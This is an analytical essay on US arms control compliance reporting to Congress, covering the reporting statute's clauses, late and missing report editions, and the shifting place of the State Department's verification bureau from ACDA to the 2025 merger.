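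On 2 December 1987, Reagan sent Congress a report that listed a new Soviet violation. Six days later, he and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which provided for far more intrusive inspections than SALT had. A secret directive Reagan issued that year had instructed officials to use the findings to keep up pressure on Moscow and to build support for better verification in future agreements. Opponents of arms control could use the same reports to argue against having any treaties.

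Defenders of the reports argued that accusing the Soviets of violations helped make arms control work. Kenneth Adelman, the director of ACDA, told Time that if only one side kept its commitments, the result was unilateral disarmament. The defenders' best example is the Krasnoyarsk radar, where Ford credited the Soviet retreat to American pressure, including a warning that there could be no START agreement until Moscow corrected the violation in a way the United States could verify.

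The chronology supports him in part. For more than three years the reports by themselves achieved little, and in March 1987 Reagan admitted that the Soviets had not corrected any of their SALT II violations or the radar. The Senate had voted 93 to 2 in February to declare the radar a clear violation, and the House did the same in May, 416 to 0. In October Gorbachev told the American secretary of state that he was halting construction for a year. The Soviets admitted the violation two years later, when Gorbachev was changing foreign policy on many fronts and might have given up an expensive, unfinished radar anyway.

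The public finding probably made it easier for Moscow to believe the American warning that START would fail unless the radar was removed. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and 93 senators had voted that the radar was illegal, so Moscow did not have to rely on an American negotiator's word. Private complaints in the Standing Consultative Commission could not have produced that vote.

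## What the reporting law requires, and how far it has been obeyed

Congress first asked for a single report on one country, then made the requirement annual in Public Law 99-145 of 1985. Reagan's *Letter to the Speaker of the House and the President* accompanied the first report under that law, which he sent in classified and unclassified versions, and offered Congress detailed secret briefings early in the new year.

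By 1992 the Soviet Union had broken up, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee thought the next report it requested on Soviet noncompliance might be the last. Congress instead expanded the reporting requirement to cover other countries' conduct under the main biological, nuclear and conventional arms treaties. Ford traces this expansion to a 1994 statute.

The reporting duty is now in section 403 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act (22 U.S.C. 2593a). OpenJurist's *22 U.S.C. § 2593A* gives the text and its amendments, the latest from 2015, and PolicyRisk's *§2593a Annual Report to Congress* shows the same wording in April 2026.

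### What each clause blocks

The president must send the report by 15 April. The deadline was 31 January until 2002, when Congress extended it by ten weeks. A fixed date discourages delay for diplomatic convenience. In September 1984 the White House could hold back the General Advisory Committee's report until after Gromyko's visit because no law yet set a date for it. A president can still send a report late when the law sets a deadline, but Congress will notice.

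Congress has also widened the report's readership. Before 2013 the report went to the Speaker of the House and the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. It now goes to six committees, the foreign relations, armed services and intelligence committees of each chamber. The "SALT hold" of the 1970s limited papers to a handful of readers, which is much harder to do with six committees. A 1999 law also requires the secretary of state to give the foreign affairs committees a copy of any summary of arms control talks that an American delegation sends home.

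The 1998 amendment did most to change who controls the report's wording. Under the earlier text, the director of ACDA prepared the report and had only to consult other agencies, including the intelligence chief. When Congress abolished ACDA, it gave the drafting to the secretary of state, whose department also negotiates treaties, and required the agreement of the director of central intelligence. The director of national intelligence has since inherited the power to withhold agreement, and so can block softer wording during drafting. The defence and energy secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have only a right to be consulted.

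The requirement that the intelligence chief concur can also block overstatement. Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, recalls that six agencies split evenly that year on whether the Soviet Union had probably broken the 150-kiloton limit. The State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA thought it had not, while ACDA, the Joint Chiefs and the defence secretary's office thought it had. Reagan broke the tie in favour of a "likely" violation, and George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge in 1990. This is one participant's memory, and he was on the side that later evidence favoured. But under the present law the intelligence chief could have refused to concur, which would have given the side with the better seismology more influence than its half of the votes.

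The 1998 amendment also requires a detailed summary, at least in the classified annexes, of what the intelligence agencies concluded about possible breaches. Cleared members of Congress can now compare those conclusions with the report's findings. Without the summary, nobody outside the executive branch could tell if policy officials had turned a firm intelligence judgement into a vague finding.

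The report itself must be unclassified, with annexes "as appropriate". Since 1999 it has also had to identify "each and every question" about other countries' compliance, in unclassified form as far as practicable. This is meant to prevent omissions, so officials must include a doubt even if it is small or awkward and they have not yet proved a violation.

The clause covers only questions about agreements with the United States, while the general duty to assess other countries covers "agreements or commitments". Officials must therefore assess compliance with political commitments, but the clause does not require them to list every doubt. In 1991 and 1992, Washington and Moscow made parallel promises, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, to give up many of their shorter-range nuclear weapons. An assistant secretary of state said in April 2006 that Russia had not fully kept its promises.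 According to Ford, no unclassified compliance report described the problem until 2020.

The law also does not make clear what counts as a question. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly observation aircraft over one another and allowed the photographs to be used only for the treaty's purposes. In 2020 Ford wrote that Russia might be using them to help target Western infrastructure, and noted that no compliance report had assessed Russia's conduct under that rule. A suspicion serious enough for an assistant secretary to publish seems to belong in a report that must list every question.

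Another 1999 clause stops officials from quietly dropping an issue. Once a significant question has appeared in a report from 1995 or later, they must discuss it every year until they have told Congress in detail how it was resolved. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) still includes an entry on Burma's past nuclear work, which the department described in its 2011 and 2012 reports, although the entry contains no new concerns or analysis.

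The clause keeps an issue in the report but does not dictate how serious a violation officials must find. In 2005 officials judged that Russia still had an offensive biological weapons programme, in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. In the next edition, in 2010, they wrote only that it remained unclear whether Russia had met its obligations. Over the same period, they went from finding a violation in Russia's chemical weapons declarations to saying they could not tell whether the declarations were complete. The 2005 findings may have been too firm, or the 2010 findings too weak. Policy may have played a part, since a new administration had taken office in between, but the public quotations are not enough to answer either question.

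Several provisions deal with Iklé's question of what happens after detection, and they make it harder to admit a breach and then treat it as harmless. For each agreement in doubt, the department must describe its efforts to resolve the matter, assess any damage to American security and recommend what to do. The 1994 amendment added two requirements for nuclear proliferation. The report must assess the combined military significance of the violations on a net basis, and if a country falls short in two consecutive reports, the second must assess what would compensate for its violations.

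Two years before the 2015 amendment, Congress had tried to deal with delay by requiring a briefing on the latest report by 15 May. The amendment replaced the briefing with a substitute report. In any year when the president misses the 15 April deadline, the director of national intelligence must send an unclassified assessment of other countries' conduct by 15 June, with a classified annex if necessary. The assessment must include cases in which a state has behaved inconsistently with its obligations, which comes close to a compliance finding.

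This gives the State Department a reason to be on time, because it could lose control of the text if it is late. It also strengthens the intelligence director, who can withhold concurrence until the deadline has passed and then write the substitute report alone. But the substitute need not cover American conduct, damage to American security or possible remedies. Congress has separately required notice of suspected violations between annual reports, mostly because of a Russian cruise missile.

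### What the law leaves open

A president who ignores the deadline faces no penalty beyond the substitute. The section doesn't cut off funding or create a right to sue. OpenJurist lists only one court decision that applied it, a 2017 case brought by the Marshall Islands, and that suit was about nuclear disarmament rather than a late report. Congress can hold hearings or use its control of budgets, but it could do both without the law.

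Nobody outside the executive branch writes or checks the report. The director of national intelligence is independent of the State Department, but the president appoints both the director and the secretary of state and can dismiss them. The director's concurrence is therefore a check on diplomats, but a poor one on a president who wants to play down violations to secure a summit.

The lack of an outside author matters most where the department judges its own government. In the 2025 edition, officials reported that the United States had met all its obligations. They wrote that when other countries had raised a legitimate concern, the United States had reviewed the matter "to confirm that all actions were in compliance", wording that leaves little room for finding a violation. In 2023 the United States had stopped giving Russia data updates, various notifications and missile telemetry under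 New START, the 2010 treaty that limited both countries' strategic nuclear weapons. Officials described this in the same edition as a lawful countermeasure to Russian violations, and they may well be right, but they did not need any outsider to agree.

The law also leaves classification to officials, who decide what is "appropriate" for an annex and how much it is "practicable" to leave unclassified. The 2025 edition has secret and top secret annexes, and its introduction acknowledges that some findings and concerns may appear only there. The department can therefore satisfy the "each and every question" clause by addressing a question only in a classified annex, and the public may never learn of it. The law requires an unclassified document for six committees but does not require its public release, which is a matter of custom.

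### Who drafts and clears the report

According to the U.S. Department of State (2024), the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability led the work on the compliance report, using facts from the intelligence agencies and from dealings with other countries. The 2025 edition repeats this account. Officials compare that material, inspection results, open sources and the accused country's explanation with the exact language of the obligation. Other agencies then comment, and the director of national intelligence must concur. The agencies hold a joint review in appropriate cases, including when another state formally complains about American conduct. The Defense Department has its own groups to check that its programmes comply.

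The reports now use two classes of finding. A "violation" is conduct that the United States has determined breaks a legal obligation. A "compliance concern" means that officials have reason to believe a state may not have complied, but are too unsure of the facts or the law to make a determination. For political commitments, the equivalent terms are "non-adherence" and "adherence concern". Reagan's officials used more grades. Having fewer leaves officials less room to shift a finding by one step, but readers learn less about how strong the evidence is.

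The drafters now exclude findings that relate only to possible future breaches. But from 2017 to 2019 they reported that Russia's suspension of a plutonium disposal agreement was not itself a violation but raised concerns about Russia's future conduct.

The 2025 edition also noted that the events it covered took place under the previous administration, and that later assessments would take into account the new administration's approach to arms control. An administration's approach may properly affect how it responds to a violation, but should not affect whether it finds one.

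The bureau that used to prepare the report had "verification" in its title, but it no longer exists under that name. DiNanno (2026), the under secretary responsible for arms control, described a broad reorganisation of his part of the department to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in March 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's hearing notice, *Arms Control and Nonproliferation in an Era of Great Power Competition* (2026), names the present unit as the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation.

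### Late, partial and missing reports

Reagan broke the annual schedule early on. After the report of 23 December 1985, he sent none in 1986 and two in 1987. The table covers the editions since 2005, all due on 15 April. It gives the dates of the unclassified editions, which may differ by some days from the dates of delivery to Congress.

| Edition | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | August 2005 | About four months |
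| 2006 to 2009 | No edition | Four deadlines missed |
| 2010 | Late July 2010 | Over three months |
| 2011 | August 2011 | About four months |
| 2012 | August 2012 | About four months |
| 2013 | July 2013 | About three months |
| 2014 | July 2014 | About three months |
| 2015 | June 2015 | About two months |
| 2016 to 2018 | April each year | None, or a few days |
| 2019 | Short version in April, full version in August | About four months for the full version |
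| 2020 | Summary on 15 April, full version after 18 June | Over nine weeks for the full version |
| 2021 to 2025 | April each year | None, or a few days |
| 2026 | No public edition known | Not established |

The gap after 2005 is the worst breach of the duty. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2010) dates the next edition to 29 July 2010. Parts of that edition dealt with Russian restrictions on observation flights as far back as 2004. Russia had publicly announced in 2007 that it was suspending the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, so nobody could have hidden that breach, but Congress waited three years for the department's verdict on it in this series.

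Muting may not explain the gap. DeSutter, who ran the verification bureau for most of those years, strongly advocated public findings, yet when she praised the reporting requirement in 2009, Congress had been waiting for a report since 2005. Judging officials by whether they report on time has a weakness, since a long clearance dispute would leave the same gap as a decision to protect a treaty partner.

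Every edition from 2005 to 2015 was late, but from 2016 the department issued at least a short version each April. The threat of having the intelligence director write a substitute, which became law in November 2015, probably helped. It can't fully explain the change, because the delay had already shrunk that June.

Officials also met the deadline by publishing a summary first and the full report later. In April 2020 the department released only an executive summary, which Loftis reviewed in *Assessing the 2020 Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Compliance Report* (2020). The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* noted that the full version followed only after the United States had announced its withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty. The new report's details of Russian violations of that treaty therefore came out after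 the decision they were meant to justify. The department had split the 2019 edition in the same way, and on 22 August that year the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report on “Adherence to and Compliance* (2019) described what was new since 2018.

It is doubtful that a summary satisfies the law. On 18 June 2020, Ford wrote that the full unclassified version and the classified annexes had not yet gone to Congress. If the summary did not count as the report, the director of national intelligence had also missed a deadline, because a substitute had been due three days earlier. If it did count, the department can meet its deadline with a short document and send the intelligence agencies' conclusions, which the law requires at least in an annex, whenever it likes.

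No 2026 edition seems to be public, but Congress may still have received one, because the committees can hold a report that the department has not released. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) lists the current Congress's hearings and bills on arms control and does not mention a new compliance report, but its subject is hotlines and launch notices rather than violations. The House committee scheduled a hearing for 30 June 2026 to question the head of the responsible bureau, then postponed it indefinitely.

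A missing 2026 report would matter more than usual because it would normally cover 2025, the last full year before New START expired in February 2026. If the president missed the April deadline, the director of national intelligence was required to send Congress an assessment by 15 June. There is no public confirmation that any director has ever sent one.

### A net assessment that Congress required and did not get

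Hafemeister's case shows how officials can meet a reporting duty on time without doing the analysis. It arose under a separate demand, a condition the Senate attached when it approved START in 1992. The president had 180 days to produce an expanded compliance report that listed Soviet violations of five agreements and acts of compliance, and compared the military significance of the two. The Senate wanted to know whether the cheating had outweighed what arms control had removed.

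The executive branch replied in March 1993, within the time allowed. Hafemeister counted 11 pages on violations, 2.3 on acts of compliance and 1.3 on the comparison. The committee had called for a report on treaty compliance "and the Military Significance of Treaty Violations", but the executive branch dropped those words from the title, along with the president's name as author.

Hafemeister looked closely at the section on the INF Treaty, which had abolished a class of land-based missiles. Officials described six violations. In one, the Soviets had briefly parked some missiles and launchers outside the boundaries of two elimination sites, and in another they had refused for ten days to let Americans X-ray missiles leaving a factory. He judged none of the six militarily significant. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles able to carry 3,154 warheads, while the United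 States had removed 856 warheads. Officials left out these totals, although the Senate committee had already published the Soviet ones. Their only overall judgement was a sentence saying that the treaty had on balance strengthened Western security.

They also listed a probable violation over SS-23 missiles that turned up in three Eastern European countries. The committee's own report had noted that American negotiators did not ask about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss similar missiles that West Germany owned. Hafemeister found that the executive branch's reply gave less detail on the issue than the committee's report did.

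He was not a neutral reader, because he had been one of the two majority staff members who worked on arms control for the committee and was judging the answer to a question he had helped to set. Page counts are also a crude measure, since it takes longer to explain a disputed breach than to record a destroyed missile. But the finding that the comparison was missing does not depend on page counts. The comparison was feasible, because the committee had published a model of how many forces would survive a nuclear exchange with and without Soviet violations.

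Hafemeister thought the drafters did not want to credit arms control with achievements. Whatever their motive, the omission worked against the Soviet Union, because a long list of breaches makes minor ones look serious when there is no indication of how much each one matters. The Senate could do little to get a better answer, because it had made the report due after its vote on START, and by March 1993 it had already given its consent.

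## The separate verification bureau, 1999 to 2026

The reporting law sets a deadline and gives the intelligence chief a say, but the wording of a finding still depends heavily on who writes the first draft. From about 1983, the drafters had their own verification bureau inside ACDA. Graham (2008), in *A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process*, thought this arrangement had strengthened the agency's "independent take on verification and compliance questions", though as a former acting director of ACDA he had reason to view it favorably. ACDA was a party to the 1980s disputes over Soviet violations, and its bureau could not settle them. But within the agency, the officials who judged compliance did not work for those who negotiated the treaties, except at the very top.

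ACDA was also separate from the State Department. Graham explained that this mattered because the department's main task is to keep good relations with other countries, so the regional officials responsible for Russia will often oppose accusing Russia of breaking a treaty, and they usually win. A verification office may therefore need independence from the diplomats responsible for the accused country as well as from treaty negotiators. ACDA provided some independence from both groups, which its abolition put at risk.

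### From a bureau to a deputy's office

Senator Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wanted to abolish ACDA. He gained the leverage to do so in 1996, because the Clinton administration needed the Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention by early 1997 so that the United States could help shape its verification rules as an original party. All four of ACDA's assistant directors had left by then, and nobody expected Helms to let the Senate confirm replacements. ACDA's director, John Holum, negotiated a merger with the State Department.

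Holum got good terms for the official who would take over his role, the Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security. The Under Secretary would attend National Security Council meetings on arms control and have a vote separate from the secretary of state's. The Under Secretary could also send memoranda to the president, but only through the secretary, who had to forward them and could attach comments.

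The verification staff did less well. Graham recalled that ACDA thought it could not get a separate bureau for them and held out for an office attached directly to the Under Secretary. But Owen Sheaks, who later headed the staff, told Washington File, a government news service, that the department had put ACDA's old verification bureau under a deputy assistant secretary in the new Arms Control Bureau (*Key U.S. Official Discusses Arms Verification, Compliance*, 2001). Both accounts may be partly right. Before his promotion, Sheaks was the Under Secretary's senior adviser on verification, so the department may have kept an adviser near the top and most of the staff lower down. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, supports Sheaks's account of the staff. It reported in *State Department* (2009) that the later verification bureau came out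 of the Arms Control Bureau.

A deputy in that position who found a breach would have had to report it to an assistant secretary whose bureau was responsible for keeping the treaty going. Members of both parties on the Senate's foreign relations and intelligence committees wrote to the president and the secretary of state to object. They wanted verification to have what Sheaks called an "independent voice", at the rank of assistant secretary or above. The report that accompanied their legislation, quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *New Arms Control Post for State Department* (2000), called for a voice "at the most senior policy-making levels".

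Holum wrote in his 2005 article *Looking Back* that a bureau's place in the hierarchy determines the level at which its officials deal with other agencies and foreign governments. Helms, the senator who had done most to abolish ACDA, helped to restore its verification bureau, because the committee he chaired sponsored the legislation. The letters came from both parties, but the lasting enthusiasm may not have, since Holum called the bureau "the darling of congressional conservatives".

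### What the 1999 law gives the post

Congress passed the law on 29 November 1999. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright set up a Bureau of Verification and Compliance by directive on 21 December, and it was fully operational on 1 February 2000, according to the State Department's *Bureau of Verification and Compliance*. The Senate confirmed Sheaks as its first head that June.

The section of the U.S. Code titled *Assistant Secretary of State for Verification and Compliance* puts one official in charge of all the State Department's work on verification and compliance, including policy and resources. The Assistant Secretary, or a delegate, must take part in every interagency group that reviews American policies or actions that directly bear on verification or compliance. Those groups include the intelligence committees that deal with signals and other technical collection. The Assistant Secretary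 is also the policy agencies' main representative to the intelligence agencies on these matters.

The president can exclude the Assistant Secretary from a group on national security grounds. The intelligence chief and the secretaries of defence and energy can do the same when a group handles exceptionally sensitive material. The foreign affairs and intelligence committees of both chambers must receive written notice of any exclusion.

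An intelligence chief who excludes the State Department's senior verification official from a group or meeting must now notify Congress. The department's Ray Cline did not have this protection during the SALT hold of 1972. But the requirement doesn't cover withholding a particular paper, so a similar hold could still go unreported.

The right to a seat also lapses if the secretary of state or the Under Secretary sits on the group, unless one of them sends the Assistant Secretary instead. Nobody has to tell Congress when this happens. Henry Kissinger's Verification Panel would have fallen under this exception once he became secretary of state.

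The law puts the Assistant Secretary in charge of the compliance parts of the annual report and of the assessments, required since 1977, of whether the United States can verify an agreement. The bureau also took on the special compliance reports that the Senate demands when it approves certain treaties, and it ran the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges treaty notifications with other governments.

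### Where the independence stops

The post is less independent than these rights make it sound. The president appoints the Assistant Secretary and can dismiss them at any time. The law does not give the Assistant Secretary a fixed term, a right to publish findings that superiors reject, or a direct channel to the president. The Assistant Secretary reports to the Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security, who also supervises the negotiators and so decides any dispute between them and the verification staff.

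The Under Secretary's independence did not last. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *National Security Bureaucracy for Arms Control, Counterproliferation, and Nonproliferation* (2009) records a May 2008 hearing at which Graham said that it "defies human nature" to expect someone who works for the secretary of state to vote against the secretary. Norman Wulf, another former ACDA official, said the separate voice had worked "sort of" well at the end of the Clinton administration and hardly at all since. An Assistant Secretary ranks one level below an Under Secretary and never had that vote.

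The law also creates a post but not a bureau. A neighbouring section of the Code establishes a Bureau of Oceans by name, whereas this one requires the secretary of state to designate one of the department's assistant secretaries for verification and compliance. It makes verification that person's "principal responsibility" and does not forbid other work. The law therefore allows a secretary to have the designated official negotiate treaties too, as later secretaries did.

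### Paula DeSutter's bureau and its critics

The bureau was at its most separate under Paula DeSutter, who succeeded Sheaks in August 2002, so her tenure is the best available test of separation. In The Foreign Service Journal she gave the SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe as an example of the work specialists can do. Whether the missiles broke the INF Treaty depended on whether Moscow still "possessed" them. In February 1991 George H. W. Bush's administration accused the Soviets of negotiating in bad faith by not disclosing the missiles, but left open whether the Soviets still possessed them. American officials obtained papers showing when the Soviets had handed the missiles over, and later discovered that each had a connecting section that would let it carry a nuclear warhead.

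According to the Arms Control Association's *News Analysis*, DeSutter said in January 2005 that for new treaties, the United States must be able to detect a breach early enough to have it reversed, or at least to reduce the threat and deny the violator any benefit. Critics noted that the administration she served had by then rejected or bypassed verification measures for three agreements.

Negotiators had been working since 1995 on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. The administration rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would burden American companies and biodefence programmes without deterring cheats, and DeSutter dismissed it as "a feel-good agreement". In July 2004 the administration also stopped supporting formal verification for a proposed ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. Its officials argued that inspectors could not reliably tell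 when suspicious material had been made or for what purpose, and that a state could hide production behind a naval fuel programme. Robert Einhorn, a former assistant secretary for nonproliferation, predicted "countless compliance disputes" with no mechanism to resolve them. Some foreign officials suspected that the administration did not want the treaty.

Both positions had a serious technical basis. Sheaks had said in 2001 that chemical and biological agreements were especially hard to verify because the same materials have peaceful uses. The bureau's attitude to the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, which George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed in May 2002, is harder to defend. The treaty was fewer than 500 words long and limited deployed nuclear warheads, but had no verification provisions. DeSutter acknowledged that it was not effectively verifiable, but thought this mattered little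 because relations with Russia had improved.

She could point out that inspections under the START treaty would continue until 2009, and her bureau openly counted a partner's friendliness among its criteria. Even so, the bureau held agreements the administration disliked to a demanding test and excused one the president had signed. Its technical judgements may all have been right, but they caused its superiors no difficulty in these three cases.

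The bureau's record on compliance gives more support to DeSutter's defenders. The 2005 report accused Russia of keeping an offensive biological weapons programme while the administration was calling Russia a friend. Officials in a bureau that existed to protect good relations would probably have used softer language. But the bureau produced no more editions during her tenure, so the evidence that it was willing to offend Moscow comes from a single report.

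Iraq raised the opposite worry, that officials would overstate violations. In his 2001 interview, Sheaks said that when people told his staff there was no information that Iraq was breaking its chemical weapons commitments, the staff replied that the Iraqis were "really good at covering it up". He was right that missing evidence does not prove innocence, particularly for a country with Iraq's history, but the same reasoning leaves an innocent country with no way to clear itself. After the invasion of 2003, American investigators found some illegal short-range missiles but no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

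David Kay, who first led that search, concluded that international inspections had worked. DeSutter was more sceptical. She thought other governments relied too much on inspectors, and she stressed that the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies had no mandate to decide whether a state had broken a treaty. Hans Blix, who had led the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq, replied in effect that national governments were more likely than inspectors to let policy influence their conclusions. DeSutter's bureau did not respond when the Arms Control Association asked what lessons it had drawn from Iraq.

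Dean Rust, who retired in 2005 after 35 years at ACDA and the State Department, described the bureau in the Arms Control Association's *Reorganization Run Amok*. John Bolton, the Under Secretary from 2001 to 2005, had strong doubts about all treaties. Rust called the verification bureau "a natural Bolton ally", because its job included looking for weaknesses in treaties. He conceded its staff kept the other bureaus "honest" and pushed hard for enforcement. But he thought its leaders overstepped under Bolton by intruding on the nonproliferation bureau's work and reopening questions that officials had already settled. As many as four officials, one from each bureau and one from Bolton's office, sometimes tried to speak for the department at a single interagency meeting.

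Rust worked in the bureau that lost most of these disputes, and he declined to judge the work that verification staff clearly led, but his account still explains a good deal. Separation protected the verification bureau from negotiators who might want to play down a violation, but the law did not protect it from an Under Secretary who wanted to make stronger claims. A bureau head who agreed with the Under Secretary had no reason to seek that protection.

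### The restructuring of 2005 and 2006

In 2004 the department's inspector general found that, of the three bureaus that had grown out of ACDA, the Arms Control Bureau had too little work and the Nonproliferation Bureau too much, and that all three competed unproductively. The inspector general recommended merging the Arms Control and Nonproliferation Bureaus and shrinking the verification bureau to a smaller, specialised unit. (Holum had heard that the recommendation was to abolish the verification bureau, but he had not seen the report, so GAO's account is the better source.) A 2005 article in National Review also favoured combining nonproliferation work in one bureau, but argued for keeping the verification bureau as a check on the diplomatic wish for "agreements merely for agreements' sake".

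Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice announced the merger of the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus in July 2005. Boese reported in *State Department Announces Reorganization* that Henry Hyde, the chairman of the House International Relations Committee, and other legislators briefly held up the merger to get more information. Despite the inspector general's advice, the verification bureau grew, taking over offices responsible for carrying out START and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. It became the Bureau of Verification, Compliance and Implementation. Department officials told GAO that Congress had made such transfers a condition of accepting the plan.

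The bureau's supporters in Congress thus helped make it larger and less separate. Officials who implement a treaty work with the other party every week and want those dealings to go smoothly. After 2006, these officials worked in the same bureau as the officials who decided whether the other party was cheating.

GAO reviewed the reorganization and concluded in July 2009 that the department could not show it had met its objectives, because it had never defined them clearly or chosen ways to measure them. The number of senior executives fell from 27 to 20, for example, but the combined number of senior executives and officials one rank below them rose from 91 to 100. Total staff in the affected bureaus fell only from 440 to 434, while the verification bureau grew from 126 to 143. A May 2006 study for the department found that 14 offices in the two remaining bureaus did overlapping work on chemical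 weapons, missile defence and other subjects.

Ten years after ACDA closed, the department still had not written the bureaus' duties into its Foreign Affairs Manual, which GAO thought contributed to the overlap. Of eight practices that GAO associates with successful mergers, the department had generally followed one, partly followed two and not followed five. It accepted GAO's recommendations. GAO assessed management, so its findings do not show whether the larger bureau judged compliance better or worse than the smaller one.

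### Lugar's wall and the later mergers

| From | Unit responsible for verification | Place in relation to the negotiators |
|---|---|---|
| About 1983 | ACDA's verification bureau | Separate bureau in an agency that also negotiated |
| April 1999 | Deputy's office in the Bureau of Arms Control | Inside the negotiating bureau |
| February 2000 | Bureau of Verification and Compliance | Separate bureau under the same Under Secretary |
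| 2006 | Bureau of Verification, Compliance and Implementation | Also carried out existing treaties |
| October 2010 | Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance | Also led on new arms control agreements |
| By 2024 | Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence and Stability | Still combined, with verification gone from the name |
| July 2025 | Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation | Also handles export controls and nuclear cooperation deals |

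In February 2010 the next secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, announced another reorganisation, which would put arms control and verification into one bureau. As Golan-Vilella reported in *State Dept. Restructures Arms Control Bureaus*, Senator Richard Lugar, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, wrote to Clinton that he would oppose changes that "continue to blur the line" between negotiators and verification staff. He argued that without a "wall of separation", the Senate could not trust the treaties presented to it.

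Lugar had good reason to write "continue". Rose Gottemoeller, who had replaced DeSutter as Assistant Secretary in 2009, was also the chief American negotiator of New START, which the two presidents signed in April 2010. The law put her in charge of assessing whether the treaty she had negotiated could be verified. The merger changed the bureau's structure to match the two jobs she was already doing.

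The department notified Congress of the plan on 11 August. The 15-day review period expired without action, and the new bureau began work on 1 October. Fewer than 35 employees moved, but the bureau now represented the United States at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and led the department's work on the nuclear test ban, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the proposed ban on producing material for weapons. The 1999 law did not help Lugar, because it protected an official's title and duties but did not mention keeping verification separate from other arms control work.

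By 2024 the department had removed "verification" and "compliance" from the bureau's name, though the bureau still prepared the compliance report. According to *Paul Dean*, a short biography from Sandia National Laboratories, Dean was the bureau's second-ranking official and also the American commissioner on the body where the United States and Russia worked out disputes over New START. The roles had merged so far that the same official handled complaints with the Russians and helped run the bureau that reported on Russian violations.

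In the latest merger, in July 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio combined this bureau with the nonproliferation bureau, leaving one assistant secretary instead of two. Kimball (2025), in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, reported that current and former officials feared that fewer senior people would have time for these subjects, and that staff cuts would remove expertise other agencies depended on. Thomas DiNanno, the Under Secretary, told the Senate in March 2026 that the merger was "long overdue". He complained that the two old bureaus had often been at odds, and described their work as now "integrated, aligned, and complementary".

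Some verification work has moved out of the merged bureau. Sheaks's staff used to help inspect foreign bases in Antarctica, where the Antarctic Treaty bans military activity. DiNanno credited a recent inspection of a Chinese station there to the new Bureau of Emerging Threats, which mainly deals with hostile uses of technology.

### Who holds the statutory post now

In late 2025, the Code still required the designation of an Assistant Secretary for Verification and Compliance. For years presidents used that title for their nominees, whatever the bureau was called. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nominations* (2017) lists Yleem Poblete under that title. She held the post in 2019, when the annual report's treatment of Iran led to a charge of partisanship. GAO's *Assistant Secretary of State (Verification and Compliance)*, which records the vacancy after she left, names Mallory Stewart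 as the nominee.

Christopher Yeaw succeeded Stewart. The record of his nomination, congress.wiki's *PN499-12*, gives his title as Assistant Secretary for Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Stability, and shows that the Senate confirmed him 53 to 43 in December 2025. Stewart was the last person nominated under the statutory title, and Yeaw runs the bureau that inherited her work, so he is very probably the official the law refers to. But the law requires the secretary of state to designate someone, and no public document seems to show that Rubio has formally designated Yeaw.

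The designation matters because the designated official has the right to attend interagency meetings, and Congress has the right to be told if that official is excluded. If nobody holds the designation, an agency that left the verification staff out of a meeting could argue that it had no exclusion to report to Congress.

Yeaw's job is also much broader than the one Congress described. In Yeaw (2025), *Opening Statement of Dr. Christopher Yeaw*, he told senators that he would pursue verifiable arms control and strengthen enforcement of existing agreements. He also promised to negotiate nuclear cooperation agreements and promote American industry as the preferred supplier of reactors to friendly countries. The department has to judge whether some of those same countries keep their nonproliferation commitments, so the bureau has a commercial as well as a diplomatic reason to play down violations.

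He has also combined the roles in public. According to RFE/RL's *New START*, at an appearance in Washington in February 2026 he accused China of a secret nuclear test and set out American aims for arms control talks with China and Russia. An official with both roles has an interest in how strong the accusation looks, because it could help push China into talks or become an obstacle once they begin.

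### Expertise and the conflict of interest

It makes sense for verification experts to help draft treaties, because they know which promises they will be able to check and can point out vague definitions before the signing, while the text can still be changed. The State Department gave this as a reason for the 2010 merger, saying that a single bureau could build verification into agreements from the beginning. DeSutter, who opposed weak treaties, made a related point when she wrote that inspections achieve little if nobody can tell whether the text permits an activity.

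Separate bureaus also waste effort. Schwartz and Wier (2025), in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration’s Plans for Reorganizing the State Department*, supported Rubio's merger of the two bureaus, though they had served as deputy assistant secretaries and disliked his staff cuts. They found the division hard to explain even to colleagues, since both bureaus had offices working on biological weapons and multilateral nuclear affairs. They thought money and staff mattered far more than how the bureaus were organised, and that the real obstacle to arms control was that Russia and China weren't interested.

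Schwartz and Wier also wanted a stronger Under Secretary to resist the regional bureaus. In its last days the Biden administration removed three Indian nuclear organisations from an American export control list, although India had not opened them to international inspection. Schwartz and Wier thought a stronger Under Secretary might have prevented this. If they are right, the strongest pressure to overlook a country's conduct comes from officials who want good relations with it, and separating negotiators from verifiers does not stop that pressure.

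Holum had argued against merging the bureaus. "Clashing perspectives make better policy," he wrote, citing the intelligence analysts at the State and Energy Departments who correctly disagreed with the CIA about Iraq's weapons. On this view, the frequent disagreement between the old bureaus that DiNanno complained about was one of their benefits. Rust's experience suggests that not every clash helps, because some of those he saw were about jurisdiction and had little to do with evidence.

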